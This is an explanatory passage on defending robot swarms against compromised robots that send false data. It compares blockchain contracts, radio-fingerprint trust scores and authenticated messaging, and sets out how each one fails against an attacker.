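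The robots' 1 GHz computers had spare capacity while running the blockchain and its digital signatures. Ten hours of simulation with 120 robots produced 74 megabytes of data per robot, and each robot used about 2 kilobytes per second of bandwidth. The delay is more restrictive, since a robot can't wait 15 seconds for a block before it brakes.

In the experiments, at most 37.5% of the robots were liars. If more than half of the robots are compromised, they can control the log itself. An attacker might manage this with fewer robots if the team splits into groups that lose contact, because the liars could form a majority in one of them. The list of members was also fixed in advance. Strobel and colleagues note that an open swarm would need a way to admit new robots, such as approval by the owners or a vote by the swarm, which is the same problem as handing out keys.

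A robot that falsifies its reports more subtly could also keep its income. Suppose six of the 24 robots report 40% and the honest ones report 25%. The average is 28.75%, and all the reports are within 20 points of it, so the contract pays the false reports as well as the honest ones. In one long simulation, two honest robots earned much less than the others because their first estimates, based on few readings, were far off. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter attackers could get around their simple contract and that other tasks will need different ones. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) propose a more general contract that designers can adapt to different kinds of observation.

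### Agreement when most robots are lying

W-MSR and the blockchain contract both compare each report with others, so a large enough group of robots sending false reports can defeat them. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) instead uses physical evidence to assess whether the sender can be trusted. This evidence could come from the radio fingerprint that reveals when several fake identities share a transmitter.

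Each message from robot $j$ to robot $i$ comes with a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A value above a half suggests an honest sender. Single observations are often wrong, so robot $i$ adds them up:

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Big(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

It includes $j$ in its average only while this score is zero or higher. If a sender's observations average a distance $c$ from one half, on the correct side, the probability of misjudging that sender after $n$ messages is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. With a weak signal, where $c$ is 0.1, this bound is 14% after 100 messages and 0.005% after 500.

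Each sender gets its own score, so liars gain nothing by outnumbering the honest robots. Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest robots eventually classify every robot correctly and agree on a common value, even if most robots are lying, as long as the honest robots can reach each other through links that don't pass through a liar.

Robots can also limit the damage before the scores settle by collecting observations for a while before they start averaging. Suppose four honest robots and six liars share a 10-metre aisle, $c$ is 0.3, and no neighbour gets a weight of more than a tenth. After 50 observations of each sender, the error is provably below about 13 metres with 95% probability, which is useless in a 10-metre aisle. After 100 observations, the limit is less than 2 millimetres. Waiting also delays the averaging, and *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended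 Version)* (2024) offers an alternative in which robots start at once but stay close to their initial values until they are more confident about their neighbours.

This approach assumes that the observations distinguish, on average, honest robots from those that send false data. Radio fingerprints do this for fake identities. But a compromised robot that transmits under its own name from its true position has a normal fingerprint, so its score rises and its false data are included in the average. Detecting it would require another kind of evidence, such as a camera that checks what the robot reports.

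The proof also assumes that errors are independent from one message to the next. A robot standing in line with an attacker may look suspicious in every measurement, and repeating the measurement won't correct that. Finally, the proof assumes that the average of each sender's observations stays the same. An attacker that behaves well for 100 messages, with an average of 0.8, builds up a score of 30. If its average then drops to 0.2, the other robots will keep trusting it for about 100 more messages.

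### What each approach has to trust

These methods can complement each other. RoboRebound's tokens and the blockchain's entries themselves rely on cryptographic authentication, and a trust score could help decide which robots get to join a blockchain. They differ in what an attacker would have to break:

| Approach | What it has to trust | Compromised robots it can withstand | What still gets through |
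|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | The keys and every robot that holds one | None | Any lie by a member |
| RoboRebound | Two chips per robot and a deterministic program | A number chosen in advance, with enough honest auditors in range | Spoofed sensors, and harm done before the switch-off |
| Blockchain with tokens | A majority of a fixed list of robots, and the rule for rejecting reports | Fewer than half | Lies close to the team's estimate |
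| Trust values from physical signals | The measurement that separates honest robots from liars | Any number, if the honest robots stay connected | Liars whose signals look normal |

All four need messages to arrive, so none of them keeps a team coordinated while its radio channel is jammed. During jamming, each robot needs a way to continue or stop safely using only its own sensors.
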